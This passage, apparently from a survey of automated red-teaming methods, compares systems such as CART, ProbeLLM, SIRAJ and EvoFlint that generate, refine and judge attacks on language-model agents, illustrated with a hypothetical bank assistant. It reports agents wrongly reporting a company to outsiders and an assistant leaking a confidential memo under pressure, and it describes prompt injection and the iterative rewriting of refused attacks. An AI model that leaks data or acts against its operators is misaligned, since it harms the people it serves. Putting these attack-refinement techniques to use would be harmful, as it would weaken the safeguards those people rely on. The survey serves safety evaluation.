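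Across four target models, 19.2% of 1,000 scenarios ended in harm, compared with 10.5% and 2.7% for two earlier methods. Variations on successful paths led to harm most often, at 27.7%, followed by new random paths at 18.0% and repaired versions of failed paths at 15.5%. Over five rounds of feedback, the rate rose unevenly from 16% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol but fell from 10% to 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Jung and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

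### Leaving the threat in plain English

A Petri seed has no formal parts, so a researcher can add a new harm by writing a sentence. The 111 seeds that Anthropic released with the first version in October 2025 include one instructing the auditor to play a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning their drip, and another instructing it to communicate only in up and down arrows. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder to recognise. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

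A seed can also fix what counts as a failure and leave the scenario to the auditor. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses one seed for each known type of failure. Each seed specifies the failure, the target and the score to use, and instructs the auditor to invent a new scenario.

Researchers who revise their seeds between runs can also find new harms. In an early study, Anthropic's researchers noticed that models acting as company agents sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders. They read transcripts from one model, picked out four factors that might explain the behaviour, and tested each separately. In one variation, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents said it was safe. Some models still reported it. The researchers had started by studying agents that expose real wrongdoing, and they found another harm,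 in which agents accuse a company over something harmless.

Petri's judge can help with such discoveries because one of its scores covers any misaligned behaviour, including behaviour not described in the seed. But a person has to notice the result and write the next seed. In 2025, Anthropic attributed this to models being good at varying a seed but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Models have improved greatly since then, but POLARIS, AgenTest and X-AgentRed all still define what counts as a harm before the first test.

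| System | What test results change automatically | What stays fixed unless a person changes it |
|---|---|---|
| POLARIS | Nothing | The policy and the graph |
| AgenTest | The simulated user's strategy | The specifications |
| X-AgentRed | The path, the tools' requirements and the links | The ten harms, the twelve causes and the set of tools |
| Petri | The auditor's approach during a conversation | The seeds and the judge's scores |

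X-AgentRed comes closest to revising its threat model automatically, since it can discover that a route to harm needs an extra step. Only Petri's loop adds new harms or actors in response to results, and it relies on the researcher to add them.

### How instructions steer the search

Small differences in the wording of plain-English instructions can change what the auditor finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They took five real sets of instructions and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were "physical harm", "loss of life" and instructions for making the poison ricin. The same attacking model used all 45 versions against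 five targets, which gave 20,812 usable results.

Averaged across types of harm, broad instructions succeeded 18.3% of the time, intermediate ones 16.1% and the most specific ones 17.3%. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest target, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm and 5.3% when they mentioned ricin, probably because the specific request triggered its safeguards.

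Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included example attacks (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1% against 18.7%). These two comparisons are weaker evidence because examples and definitions appeared only in particular sets of instructions, and there were only five sets. Overall, changing the kind of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

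Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise's coverage of risks is largely a design decision. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different problems they uncovered. Still, if the bank's testers ask only about impersonation and find little, the result may reflect their instructions as much as the assistant's behavior. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that scores in Petri can also depend on what background material the auditor receives.

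### Harms that are missing from the list

Suppose the bank's assistant tells the executor to put his mother's savings into a risky fund. Verma and colleagues recommend that financial firms list investment advice as a risk, but this bank has not. No rule in its policy forbids the advice, so POLARIS has no formula for it, and the coverage score, which counts only the policy's rules, would still be 100%. *CART* (2026) uses a grid of risks and model abilities to track and allocate its tests. The grid can show which combinations are untested, but it has no row for a risk that nobody listed.

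Inferring rules from general knowledge, as AgenTest does, fills some of these gaps. But AgenTest starts from the agent's tools, so it may miss rules about actions that need no tool, such as recommending a fund. Testers can also look for missing harms in records of real conversations, or let people explore the system without a fixed list.

Red teamers' findings then have to be added to the threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a company that uncovers a new risk through open-ended red teaming also reconsider the other risks that the new one affects. It gave NVIDIA's framework 10% on this criterion because the framework covered only risks that the company had specified in advance.

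## Choosing the next test from earlier results

Suppose the bank's testers can run 1,000 conversations and have listed twelve kinds of customer to imitate, from executors to people who claim to work at the bank. If they divide the conversations evenly, each kind gets about 83, and most of those go to stories that never work. But they learn little about the other eleven kinds if they use all the conversations on the first story that works. Statisticians call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and automated red teams use some of their standard methods for managing it.

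### Choosing a category from its record

The system described in *CART*, which Microsoft Research published in September 2026, makes this choice by risk category. Its 12 default categories range from prompt injection, where text from an untrusted source overrides the target's instructions, to refusing harmless requests. Each round has five steps:

1. Look up the record. A memory holds the number of tests and failures in each category, along with recent replies and the judge's reasons.
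2. Choose a category and a strategy. A strategy is a general way of building a test, such as adding pressure or misleading context.
3. Fetch a seed from a public benchmark, if a suitable one exists.
4. Write, run and judge the test.
5. Score the result and save it for the next round.

Each test gets a score of up to 5, which combines the judge's ratings of how severe the failure is (35%), how widely the harm would spread (25%) and how reliably the failure would recur (20%) with the judge's confidence (20%). A test without a failure scores zero. The average scores for the categories form a "weakness profile" of the target.

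CART begins by testing every category once, and it reserves every fourth round for a benchmark seed. After that it mostly picks categories by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. For each category r, with n tests and f failures so far, the program draws a random number

θ(r) ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest draw. The beta distribution describes which failure rates are plausible given the record. For an untested category it is flat from 0 to 1, so the draw may well be high. As tests accumulate, it narrows around the observed rate, and a category that keeps producing nothing rarely wins. The draw ignores severity, so a category with frequent minor failures attracts more tests than one with rare but disastrous ones.

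In a 99-round run, an opening scan of 12 tests found no failures. The first failure came in round 13, in a category for cases where a model accepts a falsehood and builds on it. Of the remaining 87 tests, 58 went to just two categories.

### Adaptive tests against replayed ones

*CART* compares this loop with static replay, which sends each stored benchmark prompt to the target unchanged. The comparison covers seven models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three families of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the adaptive tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged both the adaptive and static tests.

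| Case family | Cases | Adaptive rounds per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier: catalogued attacks and risks | 76 | 1,000 | The largest gains came where replay had found almost nothing |
| JAH: three benchmarks of harmful requests | 760 | 1,000 | The failure rate rose for every model, by 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 |
| Agentic: tasks that involve tools | 3,254 | 3,200 | Replay found almost no failures, while CART found many in every model |

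A separate experiment on the Frontier cases, with Kimi K2.6 as the target, shows how much these rates depend on the auditor. With Gemini as the judge, the failure rate was 4.1% for replay, 9.7% when Claude wrote the tests, and 77.0% when GPT-5.5 did. Across all 49 pairings of seven auditors with seven judges, the auditor accounted for 74% of the variation in failure rates and the judge for 6%, although each pairing was run only once.

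This makes it hard to say what the feedback contributes. Replay has no auditor, so the gain could come largely from having a capable model rewrite the prompts, even without any test results. A fairer control would have the same auditor rewrite the same seeds without access to the memory. The memory may matter less than it seems, because AgenTest found nearly as many violations when it chose its strategies at random.

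Microsoft's researchers say their results describe what the tests discover, "not how often failures occur in real deployments". This is true even if the failure rate stabilizes as tests accumulate. With GPT-5.5 as the auditor, the average rate across the seven judges moved only from 57.7% to 57.8% between the 225th and the 285th test, but individual judges' rates for the same target levelled off at values from 27.7% to 77.0%.

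### Searching near a failure and far from it

After choosing a category such as "claims of legal authority", testers still have to decide whether to try another executor or something new, such as a court order. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a search through a tree. Its system looks for wrong answers to questions with checkable answers, not for safety failures, but the method of choosing tests would work for either.

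Each point in the tree is a question that the target has already answered, and each branch leads to a new question derived from it. ProbeLLM derives new questions in two ways. Its broad search groups earlier questions by topic, shows the auditor a typical one from each group, and asks for a question different from all of them. Its local search changes details of a single question, such as a name or a quantity, but keeps the topic.

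To decide where to grow the tree, ProbeLLM keeps two counts for each question v. N(v) is the number of tests that have grown out of it, and E(v) is how many of those the target got wrong. E/N is therefore an estimate of how often another test from the same place will succeed in finding an error. Starting from a parent question u, the program moves to the branch with the highest upper confidence bound, or UCB:

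UCB(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

The added term is large for questions that have had few tests, and β sets its weight. The same formula determines whether the search is broad or local.

Suppose the bank's testers use this rule with β = 1, and one parent conversation has led to 20 tests. Of these, 15 came from a conversation about a will, and 6 of those 15 exposed an account. The other 5 came from a conversation with a carer, and 1 of them exposed an account.

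- Will: 6/15 + √(ln 20 / 15) = 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85
- Carer: 1/5 + √(ln 20 / 5) = 0.20 + 0.77 = 0.97

The next test goes to the carer branch, even though tests there have found failures half as often as in the will branch. If the next two tests there find nothing, its score falls to 0.81 and the search returns to the will branch. With β below about 0.6, the will branch would have come first from the start. Thompson sampling would choose randomly, using the same counts, and pick the carer branch about one time in four.

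Local search is useful only if failures cluster. Huang and colleagues assume that at least a share p of the close variants of a failing question also fail. The probability that n independent variants include another failure is then at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 20%, ten variants will include another failure at least 89% of the time.

They ran 100 tests on each of five public benchmarks for 12 models, with GPT-5.2 as the auditor. Error rates ranged from 31% to 90%, depending on the model and the benchmark. In a separate comparison of model generations on four benchmarks, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2. The error rate also depends on the auditor. GPT-5.2 got 32% of questions wrong when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did.

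Huang and colleagues compare the variety of errors found by ProbeLLM and by the original benchmarks, grouping similar errors together. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the benchmarks produced 4 groups containing 121 errors, while ProbeLLM produced 10 groups containing 108. They do not compare the error rates themselves. Such a comparison would be unfair because ProbeLLM starts its search from benchmark questions that the target has already got wrong. Llama 3.1 8B also had higher error rates on ProbeLLM's questions (71% to 90%) than on those from AutoDetect (38% to 67%), an earlier system that writes harder questions on topics where the target did badly.

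### Rewriting a test after the target refuses

Results can also show how to improve a particular test. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that use tools such as email and online banking. When an agent avoids the harm a test is meant to cause, an auditor receives a trace of everything the agent did and said, works out why the test failed, and writes a new version. For example, if the trace shows that the agent opened a planted email and recognised it as a scam, the auditor needs to revise the email but can keep the user's request.

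Their experiment includes a control that the CART experiment lacks. The same auditor, DeepSeek-R1, had three attempts at each test under three conditions. The table shows the share of initially refused tests that eventually succeeded for each model behind the agent.

| What the auditor saw | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original test | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Its earlier versions, and that they had failed | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
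| Its earlier versions and the agent's traces | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Every row has the same number of attempts, so the differences reflect the feedback. It helps with all three models, by 6 to 18 percentage points. With o4-mini, most of the gain came from seeing the earlier versions, while with the other two it came mainly from the traces.

Feedback also makes every attempt longer and more expensive. To reduce the cost, Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, first on DeepSeek-R1's successful attempts and then with reinforcement learning. Against GPT-5-mini, the small model succeeded on 49.7% of the refused tests and wrote about a third as much text as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

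### Breeding tests

Evolutionary search scores a population of tests, keeps some, and alters or combines them to produce the next generation. A language model makes the changes, because random edits to a paragraph of English mostly produce nonsense. Petri seeds could evolve this way, selected by the judge's scores.

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) evolves conversation plans. A plan is a series of phases, each with an aim and a maximum number of turns, and the auditor improvises the wording. By default, 35% of new plans are repairs, in which a language model reads the transcript of an earlier conversation and corrects what went wrong. Another 35% are free variations on an existing plan, 20% combine phases from two plans, and 10% are entirely new.

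Qiao and colleagues score each plan on the share of conversations that end in a violation and on the severity of the worst reply at any point, because a plan that never succeeds can still contain a good idea. A plan that gets a partly harmful answer before the target refuses has a success rate of zero, but it ranks above a plan that the target refuses at every turn.

After each generation, a language model also reads the conversations and writes one to three lessons about the target, which it can use when writing later plans. A lesson gains weight if results improve in the next generation. The lessons spread discoveries between plans with no common ancestor, but a lesson can also gain weight from an improvement it didn't cause.

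On 159 harmful requests from a public benchmark, EvoFlint succeeded 35.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59.7% against GPT-5.4 and 94.3% against the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. It averaged 72.1% over four targets, compared with 44.0% for X-Teaming, an earlier system that writes a new plan for every request and keeps no library.

### Finding the same failure again and again

A search that rewards only success tends to settle on one approach that works, producing what Qiao and colleagues describe as "fifty variants of the same trick". Perez and colleagues' question-writing model, for example, settled on questions with the word "invisible".

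*CART* deals with this by instructing the auditor to make each new test visibly different from recent ones in at least three respects, such as the setting, language or format, and to record which ones it changed. But the auditor sees short descriptions of only the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest scores, so in a run of 1,000 rounds, an old idea can come back once its description is no longer shown. The rule also applies within a category, so it doesn't stop two categories from taking most of the budget.

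EvoFlint applies a stricter rule when deciding whether to add a plan to its library, which has a separate section for each category of risk. Within a section, the program measures how different in meaning a new plan's description is from those of its nearest neighbours, and how well the plan performs compared with those neighbours alone. It adds the plan unless an existing one scores higher on both measures. The rule can therefore admit an unusual plan with modest results while excluding further copies of a strong one. However, the first measure compares only descriptions, and two plans with quite different descriptions may exploit the same weakness.

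Zhou and colleagues vary the tests before the search begins. For each agent and type of risk, their program has a generator write 30 starting tests, each time showing it the earlier tests for the same harmful outcome. On average, each set of 30 contained 28.4 different sequences of tool calls, compared with 18.3 when the generator wrote each test without seeing the others. Later rewrites are supposed to keep the sequence of their starting test, which should keep them from all converging on the one that works best.

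### Losing sight of the original threat

The auditor can also make a test succeed by changing what it tests. If the bank's assistant keeps refusing the executor, the auditor could rewrite the scenario to give him a registered power of attorney. The assistant would then be right to help him, but a careless judge would count its answer as a failure.

One of CART's own examples shows a subtler change. The stored prompt describes a software update that would start sending users' full prompts to a remote server, and asks whether to approve it automatically. The target advised against it. In the auditor's version, a law firm needs a similar update that night, the answer has to fit on one line of a table, and the request states that the verdict must be approval. The target entered the approval, but noted in the same line that the source was unverified and that the update would send documents outside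 the firm. The judge gave this 4.4 out of 5. Yet the target pointed out the danger both times. The original prompt tested its judgement about the update, while the new one mostly tested whether it would write down a dictated verdict.

The same thing can happen to a whole run. The JAH cases are mostly harmful requests, and replaying them shows whether the target complies. In the adaptive runs that started from them, some of the highest failure rates were for refusing harmless requests, inventing facts, and making claims about the model's own identity. One of the lowest was for giving in to an explicit attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. These are all real faults, but the rise in the overall failure rate is therefore not a rise in compliance with harmful requests.

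CART records such changes but does not prevent them. Each test has a label showing whether the auditor replayed a benchmark seed, adapted one, used one more loosely or worked without one. In a sample run of 41 tests, 37 had no seed. The label is based on the strategy the program used, not on a comparison of the texts, so a reviewer still has to read both the seed and the test to see how much they differ.

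SIRAJ instructs its auditor to preserve the original test's risk type, specific harm, tool sequence and intent. During reinforcement learning, the small model also received a reward for doing so. Zhou and colleagues set the reward at 0.4 for complete faithfulness and 1.0 for a successful attack, so a rewrite that succeeded but dropped the original harm could score higher than a faithful one that failed.

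EvoFlint ties each conversation to a particular harmful request, but counts any violation as a success while evolving its plans. ProbeLLM's definition of failure stays fixed because every question has a reference answer, but its questions can drift far from what people ask. For example, one group of GPT-5.2's errors concerned "hyperfine splitting", a fine detail in a type of spectroscopy.

A stricter approach is to reject any test that has changed too much, however well it works. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about company finances, medical research and contracts. Its program evolves harder versions of each question without changing the correct answer. A version can enter the search only if the evidence for the answer is still there, the text is plausible for the field, and the benchmark's software can still run it. The program also discards versions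 that the target never gets right, since these may be impossible to answer.

The search lowered the target's accuracy on 52.4% of the questions. A single rewrite of each question by the same language model, under the same checks for evidence and plausibility, lowered it on 12.7%. Part of this gap must come from the number of attempts, because the search could try up to 44 versions of each question.

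It is less clear whether the checks work. Kumaran and colleagues asked people to review 40 rewritten questions, 20 that the evidence check had passed and 20 that it had rejected. The reviewers accepted 39, including 19 that the check had rejected. Either the check is too strict or the reviewers missed real errors. In a further test, the researchers agreed among themselves which of 21 rewritten financial questions were faulty, and the check classified 18 correctly.

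## Checking that a failure is real and explaining it

If the judge reports that the bank's assistant read out a stranger's balance, the testers need to know whether the assistant really did so, and why, before they change any scenarios. CEGAR checks whether a failure is real by calculation, but a red team has to look for faults in its own test. If the team misses a fault, the auditor will build the next batch of scenarios around a failure that never happened.

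### Faults in the test

A spurious failure can come from several parts of a test:

- The environment is broken. The auditor mixes up two invented customers, and the lookup tool returns the wrong person's account.
- The prompt is ambiguous. A customer asks about "our account", and the scenario never specifies whether the account is joint.
- The reference answer is wrong. The scenario's notes require a refusal, although the simulated database contains a valid power of attorney.
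- The judge is too lenient about what counts as a failure. The assistant explains how executors can apply for access, and the judge records a disclosure.

The same faults can hide real failures. If the lookup tool crashes, the assistant has nothing to disclose and looks safe.

Huang and colleagues asked five people to check a sample of the questions that ProbeLLM had generated. The reviewers found 96.4% of them unambiguous and accepted the reference answer for 93.6%. The judge only had to compare the target's answer with the reference, and its verdicts matched the reviewers' every time. However, even a few wrong references can account for a large share of a strong target's measured errors. For example, if 6.4% of the questions had a wrong reference answer and GPT-5.2 answered all of those correctly, those questions would make up more than a fifth of its 29% error rate.

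### How 1,731 scenarios became 215

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) gives unusually full figures for discarded scenarios. The benchmark tests AI agents that work with services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each scenario, a user makes an ordinary request, and the agent comes across text that an outsider has planted, for example in an email or support ticket, to redirect its actions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the planted text and judged the results, and it was also the target while the benchmark was being built.

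| Stage | Scenarios left | Dropped at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scenarios, written by a language model or by hand | 1,731 | – |
| At least one full or partial success against Claude Haiku 4.5 | 648 | 1,083 |
| No more than five for each pairing of service and attack type | 258 | 390 |
| Run before a three-hour limit for each model | 215 | 43 |

Dingeto and Leeney give three reasons why the other 1,516 scenarios are missing from the final set. Some named tools that do not exist, some used record numbers that clashed with ones already in the simulated services, and some contained information that the attacking model could not interpret. These broken tests cannot account for all 1,516, because 433 of the missing scenarios had already worked against Haiku and were dropped because of the cap or the time limit. Some of the remaining 1,083 may also have been sound tests that Haiku passed.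 The filter cannot distinguish a broken test from an attack that the model resisted, since neither produces a success. It also favours scenarios that exploit Haiku's weaknesses, which biases the results for every model tested later.

A recorded success also does not guarantee that a scenario is sound. Twelve scenarios in an earlier version of the set referred to things that did not exist in the simulated services, such as a "Project Alpha channel". Some targets reported that the item was missing, while others made up a substitute, so the verdict depended partly on how a model handled a mistake in the test. Dingeto and Leeney rewrote the twelve scenarios, and the success rates changed by at most three percentage points.

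Other faults made targets look safer than they were. In the first runs against Google's Gemini 3 Flash models, a length limit cut off the attacking model's output 75 times, so those attacks never reached the target. Dingeto and Leeney corrected the limit and reran those scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they could not repair 14 such cases and counted them as failed attacks, which gave an attack success rate of 32.1%. Excluding them would raise the rate to about 34%.

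### Evidence that the harm took place

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing automated red-teaming services, with 46 scenarios set in ten agent applications that other developers built for real use. Because an agent can say it has sent an email without sending one, or send one without mentioning it, a separate program checks the outcome of each scenario in the application's own records. The program does not count the red-teaming service's report of success or an agent's claim to have leaked something as evidence.

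The required evidence depends on the harm. For a leak, the protected information must appear where an unauthorised person can read it. For an improper refund, the shop's database must show a payment newly marked as refunded during a task that did not call for a refund. The program saves the state of the records before the agent starts, so that it does not count older entries, or ones the attacker created during preparation, as the agent's actions.

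In one trial run, the target was an office assistant that could contact a second agent holding a confidential memo. The assistant refused the first request for the memo's contents but complied by the fifth message. The checking program found all three protected values in the messages between the agents and in the assistant's reply to a group chat. In another run, a coding agent received ten messages asking for a secret key in various ways. It discussed the key at length, but none of its replies contained the key, so the run did not count as a failure.

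GreyZone records crashes and timeouts separately from completed runs. A completed run without a violation shows only that the service did not produce that particular violation under those conditions.

The bank could apply the same standard by requiring three facts for every disclosure: the lookup tool returned the account, the customer had no right to see it, and the figure appears in the reply. Code can check all three, but a search for "£4,218.60" would miss a reply that puts the balance at "a little over four thousand pounds". It would also miss harms such as unsuitable investment advice, which leave no single value to search for. The bank still needs a person or a language model to judge these cases.

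### When judges agree

One way to check a judge is to have another model score the same transcripts. Dingeto and Leeney gave 178 of the transcripts Haiku had judged to GPT-5.4, and the two models' verdicts on whether harm had occurred matched in 92.1% of cases. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 labeled the transcript harmful and Haiku did not, so Haiku had probably not inflated the success rate by judging its own attacks. GPT-5.4 classed all 11 as partial successes, where the agent carries out some of the attack but something essential is missing. A more precise definition of partial success in the rubric might have resolved many of these disagreements.

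Agreement on verdicts was even higher in *CART*, where six models reviewed 282 judgments by Kimi K2.6 from a run in which Kimi was also the auditor and the target. The reviewers agreed with Kimi's verdict in 98.9% of reviews and accepted the whole judgment, including its reasons, evidence and scores, in 97.5%. The gap was widest for tests of whether the target admits uncertainty, where reviewers agreed with 98.7% of the verdicts but accepted only 89.7% of the full judgments. This gap matters much more in a refinement loop than in an ordinary benchmark, because the auditor reads the judge's reasons before writing the next test, and a correct verdict with the wrong reason can still misdirect the search.

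The 98.9% calls for caution because all the reviewers were language models, which may share the same blind spots, and they saw Kimi's judgment after making their own assessment, which could have influenced their answers. High agreement is also easy to reach when failures are rare. In a separate comparison, seven judges scored Kimi's replies to the same stored prompts. Two found no failures, while another found them in 5.5% of cases. The judges agreed about most of the replies because most were harmless, but they disagreed about whether there were any failures to fix.

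The failure rates the judges reported differed far more in the adaptive runs, but in those runs each judge's feedback influenced what the auditor tried next, so the judges were scoring different tests.

### Counterexamples that people reject

Models can agree with one another and still accept failures that people would reject. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied this in *The Counterexample Game*, using a game that philosophers play. One player defines a word, another finds a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. Language models played both parts for 20 words, including "friend", "game" and "to lie", starting from short definitions written by a philosopher.

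Five people trained in philosophy or linguistics then rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds, all by Claude Opus 4.5. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus, acting as the judge, accepted 60%. Individual raters disagreed with Opus 108 times, and in 96 of those cases the rater rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. For instance, one definition of a game excluded children's make-believe without fixed rules. Opus considered this a flaw, but four of the five raters did not think such play was a game.

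The raters often disagreed among themselves too. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of raters and was 0.42 between Opus and the majority. Opus therefore seems to have judged the relative quality of counterexamples much as the raters did, but accepted them more readily. A red team with a judge like this could rank the reported failures by the judge's severity ratings and have people review the most serious first, instead of accepting every verdict.

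Repeating the process made things worse. In 50-round games between three other models, the share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%. The share that were valid was probably even lower, because Opus accepted counterexamples too readily. The models kept repairing the definitions, which grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The later definitions read more like lists of special cases. Showing the models all the earlier rounds did not help.

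The same thing could happen to the bank's definition of a disclosure. If the auditor keeps proposing doubtful cases and another model keeps amending the rule to cover them, the rule could get longer every round without becoming more accurate. It is much easier to decide whether a reply contains an account balance than to define what makes someone a friend, and models have improved since Opus 4.5. But defining harms such as manipulation or bad advice is closer to defining a friend.

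Models used to struggle to find valid counterexamples, even when a computer could check them. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) reports that models often could not find an input that made a faulty program fail, even with a correct program for comparison.

### From single failures to a failure mode

After discarding the spurious failures, testers may still have hundreds of transcripts. To choose the next tests, they need to know what the remaining failures have in common.

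MultiMon (2023), an early system for this, looked for faults in the part of an image model that processes text. It collected pairs of sentences that the model treated as nearly identical although their meanings differed. A language model then described the patterns in these pairs, such as ignoring the word "not", and wrote new examples for each description.

In ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues do something similar for wrong answers:

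1. Describe the error. A language model compares the target's answer with the reference answer and writes down what went wrong.
2. Embed the question and the error together. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. In symbols, z(x) = emb(x ‖ error(x)), where x is the question and ‖ joins the two texts.
3. Cluster the results. An algorithm called HDBSCAN groups failures whose numbers lie close together and leaves isolated ones out.
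4. Choose the evidence. From each large cluster, the program takes a few typical failures near the centre and some from the edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the target answered correctly.
5. Describe the failure mode. A language model reads this evidence and writes a short summary.

Including the error in the second step stops the program from sorting failures by topic alone. At the bank, an executor who obtains a balance and a police officer who obtains an address are asking about different things, but in both cases the assistant accepted an unproven claim of authority. Describing that error brings the two conversations closer together.

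The correct answers in the fourth step show the limits of the failure. A language model given only conversations with executors and holders of powers of attorney might summarize the failure as disclosing balances to relatives. A similar conversation in which the assistant refused a daughter who had no legal papers would be evidence against that summary.

Huang and colleagues tested the clusters by showing people five failures, one of them from a different cluster. People identified the odd one out 93% of the time. They also rated the summaries between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for being faithful to the evidence, specific and useful.

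However, ProbeLLM left 32% to 51% of failures unclustered, depending on the target. Some of these may be the first sign of a failure mode that the search has barely explored, so testers should not discard them as noise. The clusters also depend partly on the algorithm's settings. When Huang and colleagues varied these, pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under an average of 55% to 82% of settings, depending on the target.

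A summary can also include claims that its evidence doesn't support. In one of ProbeLLM's examples, a model designing a library database gives authors a separate table but also stores their names in the table of books. The summary describes this error and suggests that it happens because the model copies familiar templates without checking the rules. The cluster shows that the error recurs, but not why. Comparing failures with similar successes cannot establish the cause either, because even the closest success may differ from the failure in several ways.

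### Testing an explanation

The assistant disclosed information to the executor but refused after the bank's testers removed the legal document, so the testers concluded that the mention of legal authority had caused the disclosure.

One refusal is weak evidence because the target's replies are partly random. If the assistant discloses the balance in 30% of such conversations, it will refuse in 70% of reruns even when nothing has changed. The testers would need nine refusals in a row to bring the probability of this happening by chance below 5% (0.7⁹ ≈ 4%).

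Deleting the will also makes the message shorter and less formal, and either change could explain the refusal. A better test would replace the will with something equally long and official that gives no authority over the account, such as a letter from the mother's tennis club.

Changing one detail at a time can also miss causes that work only in combination. To separate legal authority from bereavement, the testers can write all four versions of the conversation and work out what each explanation predicts:

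| Customer | If legal authority is enough | If bereavement is enough | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor of his late mother's will | Often discloses | Often discloses | Often discloses |
| Son with a power of attorney, mother alive | Often discloses | Rarely discloses | Rarely discloses |
| Bereaved son with no legal role | Rarely discloses | Often discloses | Rarely discloses |
| Son with no legal role, mother alive | Rarely discloses | Rarely discloses | Rarely discloses |

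The original failure fits all three explanations, so testing more executors would not help choose among them. The other rows do help, and they include conversations in which the assistant should behave well. An explanation such as "the assistant is too trusting" sounds plausible after any failure, so it is of little use unless it also predicts when the assistant will refuse. A good explanation should also predict failures in new situations, such as when a court-appointed guardian asks for a list of recent payments.

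The testers should write these predictions down before running the tests. Otherwise they can adjust the explanation to fit the results. For example, if the guardian fails to get the payments, the testers might decide that the assistant responds only to documents about death, which is a new explanation and needs new tests.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built this rule into an automated loop for testing agents such as Claude Code. Before the program designs a test, one of its agents must state why the target will fail, what condition makes the failure possible, and what observation would refute the explanation. After the test, another agent reads the record and marks the explanation as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. Confirmation requires both a harmful result and evidence in the record that the target failed for the stated reason.

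The program keeps an explanation only after repeated tests. If n tests gave a clear result and c of them confirmed the explanation, it requires

c ≥ 3 and (c + 1)/(n + 2) ≥ 0.6,

and at least one confirming test must have ended in actual harm. Three confirmations without a refutation give 4/5, or 0.8, which is enough. Adding two refutations lowers the score to 4/7, or 0.57, and the explanation fails. With a fourth confirmation it passes again, at 5/8. The program can therefore keep an explanation that a third of its tests refuted, so these explanations describe tendencies, not strict rules.

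Mao and colleagues measured the value of these steps by using the explanations to write one test for each of a set of new tasks. On average, 47.0% of the tests succeeded, compared with 33.6% when the program no longer had to state what would refute an explanation. In another experiment, they removed a critic that reviewed the explanations every ten rounds. For one target, the success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the success rate on new tasks fell by 17.8 percentage points. Explanations can thus keep producing failures on the tasks they were based on but work poorly on others.

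These figures measure how useful an explanation is for writing tests, and even a partly wrong explanation can be useful. Repairing the supposed cause gives more direct evidence that the explanation is right. Mao and colleagues did this for seven groups of explanations, for instance by adding an authorisation check before sensitive actions, and the success rate of the matching tests fell by 36 points on average. A repair that only made the target more cautious could have the same effect, so the bank's testers should also check that customers with a registered power of attorney can still see the accounts they are entitled to.

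The same model may not be good at both diagnosing a result and inventing the next test. In an experiment reported in October 2026, a target model diagnosed failed attempts well but proposed new tests poorly. The bank could therefore show the model behind its assistant the conversations in which the assistant refused, ask it what prevented a disclosure, and have another model write the next batch of tests. The target's answer would still be a hypothesis, since a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be convincing but wrong.

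## Narrowing and widening categories of test queries

Once the bank's testers have explained a failure, they have to decide how broadly to describe it. "Executors who ask for a balance" covers fewer customers than "relatives who ask about an account", but with more failures per customer. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) automate the search for such descriptions in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. Their programs look for categories of queries that often make a model break a principle of its character specification, a list of statements about how it should behave.

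A category is a list of attributes, each a sentence about the query, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." A query belongs to the category if every attribute is true of it, so adding an attribute narrows the category and dropping one widens it.

### Four models besides the target

The method needs a category generator to propose categories and a query generator to write queries that fit them. To train both, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million opening messages from public datasets, 85% of them from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message with ten attributes, and the researchers sorted these into four categories of one, two, three and four attributes. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model to write categories like these, and another to write a query when given a category.

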